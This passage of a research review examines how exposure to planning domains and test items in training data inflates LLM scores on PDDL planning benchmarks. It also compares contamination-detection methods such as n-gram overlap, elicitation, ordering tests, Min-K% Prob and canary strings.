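Huang and colleagues measured something similar, the share of plans that were executable. They call a plan executable if every action's preconditions hold when it is taken, even if the plan doesn't reach the goal, and they counted only plans with more than three actions. After ordinary fine-tuning, 20.1% of the plans for Hanoi and Storage were executable. Shuffling the order of the rules and facts in the training prompts raised this to 75.5%. When the training plans also spelled out each action's preconditions and effects, it reached 100%, but none of these plans was valid.

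So the fine-tuned models could apply unfamiliar rules well enough to make legal moves, but they lacked a way to choose among them. In a domain they were trained on, they can choose by following a routine, such as the two-stage recipe for Blocksworld. Thousands of examples from Ferry and Transport teach a model how to deliver things, which doesn't help it move a tower of discs in Hanoi. If every test problem comes from a domain with a familiar routine, a coverage score does not show whether a model can work out a plan or has only learned the routines.

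### Training under changing names

Belcamino and colleagues also trained three variants of their model to find out what it had learned.

In one variant, they replaced the names of all types, actions, facts and objects with short symbols such as "a_0" and "p_3". They chose new symbols for each example, so the model could not reuse a symbol's meaning from one problem in the next. They introduced the symbols gradually, renaming example i of N with probability (i − 1)/(N − 1), so training began with ordinary names and ended with only symbols. All the test problems used new symbols.

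Another variant kept the names but shortened each line of the plan by removing its number and parentheses, so "00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2)" became "move truck1 depot1 depot2". A program restored the original format before VAL checked the plan.

The last variant replaced imitation with trial and error, starting from a model trained for one pass on the shortened plans. For each problem, the model wrote several plans, VAL scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. A valid plan received a reward of 1, no matter how much it differed from the classical planner's. A legal plan that missed the goal received 0.1, and a plan with an impossible action received −0.1.

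The table gives the number of problems solved out of 100 in each trained domain.

| Domain | Ordinary training | New symbols | Shortened plans | Reward from VAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 90 | 100 | 4 | 92 |
| Childsnack | 91 | 90 | 95 | 88 |
| Ferry | 99 | 96 | 95 | 92 |
| Floortile | 100 | 93 | 73 | 80 |
| Maintenance | 98 | 0 | 99 | 98 |
| Miconic | 95 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Parking | 56 | 45 | 62 | 14 |
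| Satellite | 16 | 13 | 16 | 34 |
| Spanner | 100 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Transport | 84 | 86 | 88 | 91 |
| **Average** | **82.9** | **71.4** | **72.2** | **78.1** |

Most of the fall from 82.9% to 71.4% came from one domain. The number of Maintenance problems solved dropped from 98 to 0, which accounts for 98 of the 115 problems lost. Across the other nine domains, the average fell only from 81.2% to 79.3%, and in Blocksworld the variant with meaningless symbols scored higher than the original. Belcamino and colleagues take the overall fall as confirmation that the model used the meanings of the names, but the table supports a narrower claim.

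The researchers suggest that in Maintenance the model relied on particular symbols staying the same from one problem to the next. That is possible, but a fault in how the program renamed that domain's files could also explain why the score fell to exactly zero there and hardly changed elsewhere. Reading the failed plans would be the quickest way to find out.

The shortened plans also had an uneven effect. Of the 107 problems lost, 86 were in Blocksworld, where the score fell from 90 to 4. But the Blocksworld score was unstable even in ordinary training, at 96 after the first pass, 50 after the second and 90 after the third. Each variant was trained only once, so it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from the format and how much from stopping training at a low point.

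All three variants solved 0% of the problems in Rover and Briefcase. The variant trained with rewards had no reason to copy the planner's exact plans after its first pass, so its failure rules out the explanation that the original model failed in new domains because it was trained to copy those plans.

The variant with new symbols matters most for the debate about renamed tests. It solved about 79% of the problems in nine domains under names that were not in its training data, but none in an untrained domain. A model can therefore score well on freshly renamed problems without any general ability to plan, if its training included the same domains under many different names. The experiment confirms, at least in a small model, that such training can have the effect previously only suspected in large commercial models with good scores on renamed domains.

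A model trained under a single set of names can fail when the names change. Huang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned model Blocksworld and Logistics problems with misleading names, including "attack" and "feast", and it solved none. In Blocksworld, it tended to answer with the original actions, such as unstacking and putting down blocks, even when the prompt supplied the first action in the new vocabulary.

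The plans were often sensible Blocksworld plans for a different problem. One included "put down object 1", although neither the renamed problem nor the original contained an "object 1".

This is about as direct as evidence of recall can be in a planning test, because the words in the answer came from the training data, not the prompt. Huang and colleagues mention the optimistic interpretation that the model had linked the renamed rules to Blocksworld. But the model may have used a simpler cue, recognising the layout of the text without connecting the rules. The renamed prompt kept the original's sentence patterns, so that "I am playing with a set of blocks" became "I am playing with a set of objects", and it listed the numbered rules in the same order.

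### How much the zeros prove

Belcamino and colleagues describe their result as strong evidence of a gap in their setting and make no general claim about fine-tuning. They tested one small model on two domains it had not been trained on. Corrêa and colleagues found that two much larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, can plan even when the names in a problem are unfamiliar.

Rover and Briefcase are also public domains. They were held out only from the fine-tuning data, and Qwen's pretraining data may well have included both. Such exposure would normally inflate a score, so it can't explain a zero. However, the experiment compares heavy, recent training on a domain with an unknown and probably small amount of earlier exposure, rather than familiar rules with entirely new ones.

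The difficulty of the problems is another possible cause. Even with 4,000 training examples, the model solved only 16 of 100 problems in Satellite. If Rover is as hard for a model of this size, a copy trained on Rover might still have scored close to zero. Training such a copy would be a simple, direct way to measure the effect of exposure on these two domains.

Huang and colleagues report a score of zero for the fine-tuned model, but their appendix shows that it solved 12.2% of the problems in Hanoi and Storage when it had three attempts at each. After reinforcement learning on a small set of longer problems from the trained domains, it solved 12.5%. They conclude that it had developed general planning strategies. A likelier explanation is that the fine-tuned model could already produce these plans occasionally, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to produce them on the first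 attempt.

*ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024) found considerably more transfer, but on questions about planning instead of whole plans. Its seven types of question include whether an action is possible in a given state, what would be true after the action, whether a fact can ever become true, whether a sequence of actions is a valid plan, and whether a plan contains an unnecessary step. Each type comes in a yes/no and a four-option version.

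Kokel and colleagues fine-tuned IBM's Granite-code 8B on questions from eight domains and tested it on those domains and five others. Four of the five are public. The researchers wrote the fifth, Swap, in which the only action is for two agents to exchange what they hold.

| | Eight trained domains | Five held-out domains |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, before fine-tuning | 51.4% | 44.7% |
| Yes/no, after fine-tuning | 95.7% | 81.2% |
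| Yes/no, best other model | 81.1% | 82.8% |
| Multiple choice, before fine-tuning | 20.2% | 17.0% |
| Multiple choice, after fine-tuning | 93.4% | 70.9% |
| Multiple choice, best other model | 77.7% | 78.1% |

The rows for other models give the highest average that any single model reached across the seven types of question.

Guessing would give 50% on the yes/no questions and 25% on the others, so the untrained model did no better than chance. Some of its improvement must have come from learning the expected answer format. When the prompt included two worked examples, the untrained model scored 49.8% and 31.4% on the held-out domains, which were not used in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved on these fairer baselines by 31 and 39 points, a large gain.

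The same table gives a rough estimate of how much familiarity with a domain raises a score. Other models scored about the same on both groups of domains, but the fine-tuned model did better on the ones it was trained on, by 14.5 points on yes/no questions and 22.5 on multiple choice. Most of that difference is probably due to the training, although the test has only ten questions of each type per domain.

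This result is consistent with the zeros, because a model can get a question right by checking one action or eliminating three options, whereas a plan fails if any of its steps is wrong. A model that chooses a suitable action 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would complete a ten-step plan about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and a twenty-step plan about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A model with partial knowledge of an unfamiliar domain can therefore answer questions well but produce very few valid plans.

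Kokel and colleagues tested whether training a model on the questions helps it write plans. After training, the model solved 44 of 600 Blocksworld problems on PlanBench, up from 24, and 15 of 285 Logistics problems, up from 14. Both domains were among the eight used in training, so these small gains don't show that the model got better at writing plans in a new domain.

### Why filters miss most duplicates

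In the planning experiments, the researchers deliberately supplied thousands of examples. The experiments don't show how often similar material enters a model's training data by accident. People can check that only for models whose training data is published.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for items from four tests: MBPP and CodeForces (programming), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and MuSR (long stories, in this case murder mysteries with two suspects). They searched all of the fine-tuning data and a random 1% of the pretraining text, about 260 gigabytes in total.

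They first used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. For each programming problem, they kept the 0.1% of training texts with the closest lists. Two programming exercises can be about the same subject but ask for different things, so they then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, check up to 100 of these candidates per problem and training dataset. A candidate counted as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem.

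On pairs the researchers had labelled by hand, the judge marked at most 5.5% of non-duplicates as duplicates, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces duplicates in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. The shares in the opening section, all of MBPP and 76% of CodeForces, are therefore probably underestimates for this data.

The ZebraLogic items needed no judge, because they were in the reinforcement-learning data word for word. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 18% to 28.4% in an earlier stage of training, in whose data the researchers found no duplicates, and then to 32.9% in the reinforcement-learning stage. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the second rise to the leaked items. If they are right, training on at least 49.5% of the test set added at most 4.5 points, which is surprisingly little.

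Developers try to remove test items from their training data, usually by looking for shared strings, such as any run of 13 words that also occurs in a test item. The table shows the share of confirmed duplicates that each of several published methods would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared string of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared run of 13 words (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
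| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These filters fail because most duplicates share hardly any text with the test item. One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s in any substring. Its duplicate in the training data asks for the largest sum of any unbroken run in a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same, but no string search could match them. Pairs like this, which ask different questions but use the same algorithm, made up 63.2% of the CodeForces duplicates and 42.9% of a sample from MBPP. Near-verbatim copies made up only 15.3% and 2.2%, respectively.

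A stricter string filter would not help much with such pairs, because it would have to flag very short matches and would then delete large amounts of harmless text.

### Gains on items with no duplicate

To measure how duplicates affect a score, Spiesberger and colleagues split three of the tests in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half only. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions used in training. If the model merely memorised answers, its score should have risen only on the duplicated half.

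They also chose a related test for each of the three, to see whether the model had improved at that kind of reasoning in general. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | Duplicated half | Other half | Related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR**, before training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| **ZebraLogic**, before training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
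| Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Reordered clues, new categories | 36.0 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| The same, also reworded | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| **MBPP**, before training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Each semantic duplicate for MuSR was a new story that kept the logical structure of an existing one but changed the evidence about the innocent suspect. Training on these duplicates raised the score by almost 22 points on mysteries that had no duplicate in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers instead trained the model on the texts in Olmo's data that were closest to MuSR but not duplicates, the score changed by less than three points, so material on a similar subject was not enough to produce the larger gain.

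Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gain spreads to other items of the same test but not to related tests. Their evidence that related tests don't benefit is weaker. The related test for MuSR was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored barely above chance, so a real improvement might not have shown up. The related test for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The related test for MBPP, HumanEval, is a much closer match, and the semantic duplicates raised the score on it by almost 12 points.

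A second experiment used a more realistic dose. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were semantic duplicates of a given test item, so

share of duplicates per test item = 0.001 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000

The researchers applied this rate to MuSR. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then fine-tuned fresh copies on the same set with 500 examples replaced by duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes, the contaminated copies scored higher on the other 125 mysteries, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B.

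This dose is higher than "realistic" suggests. The researchers took the rate from MBPP, a collection of beginners' exercises that appear all over the web, but they found no duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched. They also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so one training example in twenty was a murder mystery. For Olmo 3, about half of the final gap arose because the clean copy got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The results for the two Qwen models are stronger evidence, because their clean copies improved and the contaminated ones still finished well ahead.

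### From stories and code to planning

None of these tests is a PDDL planning test, so the figures of 22 points and 4 in 10,000 can't be assumed to apply to Blocksworld, and the mechanisms behind them are a better guide.

Shallow generalization has a close counterpart in planning, with a domain in place of a test. New problems in a trained domain correspond to the half without duplicates, and other domains correspond to the related tests. In this comparison, the 82.9% and 0% that Belcamino and colleagues report are an extreme case of the same pattern. The pattern is likely to be strong in planning because all problems in a domain share the same rules and often the same solution routine, while two murder mysteries may share little beyond their format.

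String filters would probably do badly on planning problems as well, because they would miss relabelled problems and could also remove too much. All Blocksworld problems share one domain file, so a filter that compares whole prompts would flag nearly all Blocksworld material, including textbook pages that contain no test problem.

The ZebraLogic results suggest that such duplicates don't always help. Of the three tests, this one is the most like a formal planning problem, and swapping its categories and reordering its clues is much like renaming a domain. Training on the altered puzzles either left the score unchanged or lowered it. Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the original puzzles, which complicates the result, but it agrees with the failure of Huang and colleagues' model on renamed Blocksworld. By contrast, the model that Belcamino and colleagues trained under constantly changing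 symbols did cope with new ones. A few renamed copies in the training data may therefore have little effect, even though systematic training under many names can have a large one.

The planning experiments also used far more examples from each domain than a model is likely to see by accident. Fine-tuning on 4,000 problems per domain resembles what a developer might do deliberately, and is very different from including a few hundred Blocksworld plans among trillions of words. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of French and English models, including a version deliberately trained on test data late in its pretraining. Its scores improved less than its developers had expected, and there seemed to be a limit to how far the scores could rise without damaging the model's general language ability.

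Contamination may also distort comparisons between models less than it distorts the scores themselves. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) used 74 models with known doses of contamination to calibrate a measure, then applied it to 47 public models. Contamination mostly raised their scores by similar amounts and rarely changed their order. If the same holds for planning tests, a ranking of language models by coverage could be roughly right even if every score in it is too high. A comparison with a classical planner can still be misleading, because exposure can raise the language model's score but not the planner's.

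## Checking whether a model has met a domain

Researchers who control a model's training data can measure how exposure to a domain changes its score. Most testers have only a finished model and a planning domain, and want to know whether the domain was in the training data. They can compare texts, ask the model to reproduce the domain, examine the probabilities it assigns to the domain's text, or rely on dates and hidden markers. Most of these methods can detect only a particular wording of the domain.

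### Measuring text overlap

The most direct check is to search the training data for the domain's text, usually for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The 13-word rule for GPT-3 gives only a yes or a no. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used a graded measure:

contamination rate = contaminated tokens in the test item ÷ all tokens in the test item

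A token counts as contaminated if it belongs to a run of at least ten tokens that also occurs in the training data. The run and its match in the training data may differ in up to four places, but not in the first ten tokens or the last token.

Llama 2 is Meta's own model, so Touvron and colleagues at Meta could search its entire training set. The search took about seven hours on an estimated 1,500 processor cores. They then checked whether the model scored higher on questions that overlapped more with the training set. On the humanities questions in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the largest Llama 2 model scored 85.8% on items with an overlap rate of at least 80%, and 62.2% on items with a rate below 20%. Overlap may have raised the scores, but widely copied questions may also be easier for other reasons.

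The rate depends heavily on its settings, so two published rates are comparable only if their settings match. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) applies the Llama 2 definition to training documents, using runs of six tokens. In one comparison, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% cut the share of documents counted as contaminated from 76% to 43%. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), the developers of Llama 3 changed the minimum run from ten tokens to eight.

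Finding a planning domain's file in the training data does not show that the model has seen any problems or plans, because the file contains only the rules. Some reading tests raise the same issue, because their passages come from the web but their questions and answers don't.

### How renaming hides an overlap

The Grid domain, in which a robot carries keys around a grid and unlocks places, has this action, shown here with shorter variable names:

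```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?here ?next ?k ?s)
  :precondition (and (place ?here) (place ?next)
                     (key ?k) (shape ?s)
                     (conn ?here ?next)
                     (key-shape ?k ?s)
                     (lock-shape ?next ?s)
                     (at-robot ?here) (locked ?next)
                     (holding ?k))
  :effect (and (open ?next) (not (locked ?next))))
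```

Suppose a tester ignores the variables, the brackets and PDDL's own keywords, and counts each remaining name as one token. The action then has 13 tokens:

unlock, place, place, key, shape, conn, key-shape, lock-shape, at-robot, locked, holding, open, locked

The table shows the contamination rate of this action, taken by itself, if the training data contains one of four versions of it.

| Version in the training data | Longest matching run | Contamination rate |
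|---|---|---|
| Identical | 13 tokens | 13/13 = 100% |
| "open" renamed "unlocked" | 13 tokens, with one permitted difference | at least 12/13 = 92% |
| "conn" renamed "connected" | 7 tokens | 0% |
| Every name replaced ("act1", "pred1" and so on) | none | 0% |

All four versions have the same rules. In the third, a single new name reduces the rate to zero because it splits the action into runs of five and seven tokens. In a complete file, a run can continue into the next action, so small changes lower the rate less. But if every name is new, the rate stays at zero however long the file is.

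If the tester didn't ignore keywords and variables, the fully renamed version would still share an 11-token run with the original, from ":parameters" to the bracket after "and". Any other action that lists the same four variables would share it too, even if its rules were completely different.

### What Text2World compared

*TEXT2WORLD* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to planning domains. Its benchmark of 103 domains tests whether language models can write PDDL from English descriptions. The paper reports an average contamination rate of 0.04 for these domains and 0.47 for the domains in two earlier studies.

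Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first 20 tokens of each domain file, had it write the rest, and compared the result with the real file. They compared runs of ten tokens, allowing up to four differences, and left out PDDL keywords and variables. They did not search any training data, so the 4% figure does not measure how much of the benchmark's text occurs in a model's training data.

The figure of 0.04 measures how much of a file GPT-4 reproduced from a very short beginning. In the Grid file, the first 20 tokens cover little more than the domain's name and the opening declarations. A model trained on the file could still continue it in different words, perhaps because its training data also included several other versions of Grid.

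GPT-4 may well have trained on many of these domains. Hu and colleagues collected 1,801 PDDL files from public repositories and planning competitions, then removed near-duplicates, faulty files and very large domains. None of these steps selects for domains that a model has not seen.

The contrast with 0.47 is more informative because the same procedure produced both figures. It suggests that GPT-4 had memorised the wording of the earlier domains much better. A model can know a domain's rules without being able to recite its file, so Hu and colleagues go too far when they take the low rate as a sign that scores on their benchmark reflect understanding of the domains instead of memorisation. They concede that contamination is difficult to eliminate because PDDL is so widely used. They tested 16 models but ran this check only on GPT-4, so it provides little evidence about what the others had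 seen.

### Asking a model to reproduce a test

Text2World's check is a simple form of elicitation, in which a tester tries to get a model to produce material it could know only from training. Tantakoun and colleagues note that chatbots now often write out whole domains such as Blocksworld even without an explicit request.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a much more thorough attempt to check what models have already seen, for coding instead of planning. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on past bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the project's code and has to write a fix, which hidden tests check. The original human fixes are public.

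OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included this parameter and the approximate version of the software that introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, human fix and tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific information had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the cases rated "strong" to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and OpenAI staff reviewed the examples for publication.

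All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI published one example for each model but no overall rate. The audit is good evidence that exposure occurred, but it does not show how many tasks the exposure affected or how much it raised the scores.

Gemini's example is the most convincing of the three, because the prompt identified the task only by its number and Gemini answered with details from the task's description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames.

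GPT-5.2 received a hint that the software "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". The fix was to return early if the username or password was missing. A programmer who knew the software could have guessed much of the fix from the hint.

Claude quoted, word for word, a code comment that the fix deleted. This shows that Claude had seen the project's code as it was before the fix, but every model receives that code during the test anyway. The quote is weaker evidence that Claude had seen the fix itself.

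OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, so a benchmark can have relatively little contamination and still be a poor test.

A planning version of the audit should ask for details that nobody could work out from the rules, such as the exact starting positions in a published 20-block problem. The rules themselves are a worse choice, because a model can infer many preconditions and effects from clear names, as the ALPSBench results showed. For example, a model asked to complete an action called "unlock" will probably require the robot to hold a key even if it has never seen Grid. The tester can account for such guesses by running the same prompts on a newly written domain with equally clear names. The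 results then point to recall only if the model's answers match the published domain markedly better than the new one.

Published plans can also reveal that a model has seen a domain. If ten packages can be delivered in any order, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so a model that repeats an irregular published order has almost certainly seen the plan. Repeating a plan that delivers the packages in numerical order is not evidence of this, because a model could easily choose that order without having seen the plan.

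Elicitation can miss exposure because a model may have learned a solution method without memorising any file word for word. The model may also refuse to answer, or need a prompt that nobody tried. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Sokoban even when random names replaced the original ones, which showed that it was familiar with the domain, but not that it had seen any of the test problems.

### The ordering test

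A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text given the tokens before it. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the text's log-probability. Training raises the log-probability of the training texts, so testers can use it to look for signs that a model was trained on a benchmark, even if the model never reproduces the benchmark.

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order of a benchmark's items to detect whether a model was trained on it. If the creators shuffled the items before publishing them, a model that has never seen the benchmark should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than any other. But if its training data contained the file, the model may assign the published order a higher probability than a new shuffle.

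The basic version of the test compares the published order with many random ones:

p = (random orders with a higher log-probability than the published order + 1) ÷ (random orders + 1)

This p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model had not seen the file. If none of 99 random orders scores higher than the published one, p = 1/100. If 30 score higher, p = 31/100, which is no evidence of exposure.

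Very small p-values would need an enormous number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version. It cuts the benchmark into consecutive pieces, shuffles the items within each piece, and calculates for each one:

s = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders

If the model has not seen the domain, the average of s should be close to zero. A t-test then checks whether the average differs from zero and gives the p-value.

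To find out how little exposure the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on ordinary text plus ten benchmarks. The three benchmarks that appeared once gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test did not detect them. The seven that appeared at least ten times all gave p-values below one in ten billion. In a second experiment, the limit of reliable detection was about four copies.

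They also applied the test to four public models and eight benchmarks, and found little evidence of exposure. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions. Among about thirty comparisons, one value that low is only borderline evidence.

A significant result is strong evidence of contamination if the published order is arbitrary. Planning benchmarks often fail this condition because their problems are ordered from small to large. A model may assign that order a higher probability even if it was never trained on the files. Testers could shuffle problems only with others of the same size, and creators of new benchmarks could shuffle all the problems once before publication, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

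The test's larger limitation for planning is that it detects only copies of the benchmark file in its published order. It would not detect training on freshly generated Blocksworld problems, even if many were isomorphic to the benchmark's.

### Min-K% Prob and the problem of fair comparisons

Min-K% Prob works on a single text and ignores the order of a benchmark. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their score uses only the least likely tokens:

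Min-K% score = average of log p(token, given the preceding tokens) over the k% of tokens with the lowest probability

The paper uses k = 20, so the score for a ten-token text is the average log-probability of its two least likely tokens. If these have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is (−4.61 − 3.22)/2 = −3.91. If they had probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the score would be −1.41, and this higher value would suggest that the model has seen the text.

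Researchers usually measure such a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random seen text higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles that Shi and colleagues collected. The "seen" articles dated from before 2017, and the "unseen" ones described events after the start of 2023.

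Later work casts doubt on this result because old and new articles differ in more than their presence in the training data. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model, identified 94.7% of the old articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones. A detector can therefore do well on WikiMIA by telling old writing from new.

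For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues used open models whose developers had published both the training data and its order. They took a copy of each model saved partway through training and compared texts it had already been trained on with texts that came later in the order. Both groups came from the same shuffled collection, and word-counting classifiers could not tell them apart. Min-K% Prob did no better than guessing on this split, with an AUC between 0.489 and 0.502 for five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

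This does not show that detection is always impossible, because the models were small and most of the texts had appeared only once in training. Shi and colleagues found that detection gets easier with larger models, longer texts and more repetitions. Repetition should make widely copied planning domains such as Blocksworld easier to detect, but there is already good reason to suspect that a model has seen Blocksworld without running a statistical test.

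PDDL's repetitiveness causes a further problem. Once a file has listed a fact such as "key-shape", later uses are easy to predict, so even a new domain may contain few low-probability tokens. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that Min-K% Prob tends to mistake unseen text for training data if it consists of common words. Renaming causes the opposite error. The model assigns random strings a low probability where they first appear, so a familiar domain can look new.

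Comparing an old competition domain with a newly written one would repeat the flaw in WikiMIA, because the two files may also differ in style and choice of names. A better comparison needs domains of the same age and type, some known to be in the training data and others known not to be. Such domains are rarely available for commercial models.

Outsiders often cannot run the ordering test or Min-K% Prob on commercial models, because both need the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies, and many commercial services return only the model's answer. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki and Kanoulas, 2026) compared methods designed for this situation and found that all of them had an AUC of about 0.5, which is chance level, across several models. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues,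 2025) found that detection methods can also fall close to chance on contaminated reasoning models.

Methods that combine evidence from many items have not done much better. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran 335 checks and got the correct answer in 201, or 60%. One method raised false alarms when the comparison texts differed in kind from the benchmark, while another had too few items to detect anything. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace open records of what a model trained on.

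### Dates and hidden markers

Comparing dates avoids most of these difficulties, because a domain written after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. The tester needs only two reliable dates, when the model's training ended and when the domain was written.

A model's training cutoff is easy to get wrong because developers often publish one that covers only pretraining. Llama 2's pretraining data ended in September 2022, but some of its tuning data ran to July 2023. A domain from early 2023 is too recent for the pretraining data but could still be in the tuning data. Testers need the cutoff for the last stage of training and the exact version of the model, since a developer may update a model without changing its name.

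The date that counts for a domain is the first day someone outside the project could have copied it. A benchmark paper published in June may use domains that its creators put on GitHub in January. Even if this date and the model's training cutoff are both correct, comparing them can only rule out training on those particular files. An equivalent domain that uses other names may have been public for twenty years. A model with web access can also find published answers during the test, whatever its training cutoff.

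A canary string is a long random marker that a benchmark's creators put into every file. Developers can search for the string and remove any document that contains it before training. In a PDDL file it can go in a comment, which starts with a semicolon and has no effect on the rules:

```
; benchmark data, do not train on this file
; canary 4be1c07a92d35f68a1e47b0c9d26f835
```

The string can also reveal a leak afterwards. A tester gives the model the first half and asks for the rest. The chance of guessing the last 16 characters of this example is 1 in 16¹⁶, or about 1 in 18 quintillion, so a correct answer means the string was almost certainly in the training data. The string may have come from a web page that discusses the benchmark rather than from the benchmark itself, so the tester should check where else it appears.

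Canary strings work only if people cooperate. OpenAI advises benchmark creators and developers to use password protection for published datasets and to filter strictly by canary string. But a developer can ignore the string, and anyone who copies the file can remove the comment containing it, deliberately or not. Programs that read PDDL discard comments, so problems and plans generated from the domain won't contain the string either.

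| Method | What it needs | What a positive result shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | The training data | The training data contains much of the domain's text | Renamed or reworded versions |
| Elicitation | Access to the model, and details that it could not guess | The model has memorised part of the text | Exposure that the model cannot or will not recite |
| Ordering test | Token probabilities and an arbitrary published order | The training data contained the benchmark in that order | Rare copies, reordered copies, new problems from the same domain |
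| Min-K% Prob | Token probabilities and comparable seen and unseen texts | The text is unusually predictable, perhaps because of exposure | Most texts that appeared only once, and renamed versions |
| Date after training | Reliable dates for the model and the domain | These files were not in the training data | Older equivalents of the domain |
| Canary string | A marker in every file from the start | The marker was in the training data | Copies without the marker |

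### Why finding nothing does not prove novelty

A negative result can mean that the model never saw the domain or that the test was too weak to notice. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula that helps to tell these apart. Suppose a detector gives every test item a score, such as its Min-K% score, and the tester compares the average with that of items known to be unseen. The smallest share of exposed items that this comparison can reliably find is about

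smallest detectable share = 2.486 ÷ (e × √m)

Here m is the number of test items, and e measures how well the detector separates seen from unseen texts. It is the difference between the average scores of the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen texts' scores. The constant 2.486 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting exposure with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The table shows the formula's results for the 600 Blocksworld problems in PlanBench and for a set of 45 problems, the number Corrêa and colleagues used in each domain. The AUC values are calculated from e, assuming that both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

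| Quality of the detector | 600 problems | 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.2 (AUC about 0.56) | 51% | not detectable, even if the model saw all 45 |
| e = 0.82 (AUC about 0.72) | 12% | 45% |

With the weaker detector, a model that had trained on 200 of the 600 PlanBench problems would still often pass. That detector would need about 15,000 problems to detect that a model had trained on a tenth of them. Even a detector as good as Min-K% Prob seemed to be on WikiMIA would often miss a model that had trained on 50 of the 600.

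These figures are only rough. Shihab and colleagues tested this kind of calculation and found the recommended number of items unreliable in all nine cases that passed their validity checks. Simulating the actual test beforehand worked better. With either method, a report of "no contamination found" means little unless the testers also state how much contamination they could have detected.

The formula also assumes that training on some items does not change the scores of the others. This is doubtful for planning, where problems in a domain share the same rules and names. Training a model on half of a Blocksworld set may raise its scores on the other half almost as much, and comparing the two halves will then show no difference.

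A model can know a domain without having seen the test problems, so even a perfect detector of test text would not show whether the model has met the domain. The model that Belcamino and colleagues trained under changing symbols solved most of its test problems because it had trained on the same domains, yet a search of its training data for the exact text of those problems could correctly find nothing.

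## Telling unfamiliarity apart from difficulty

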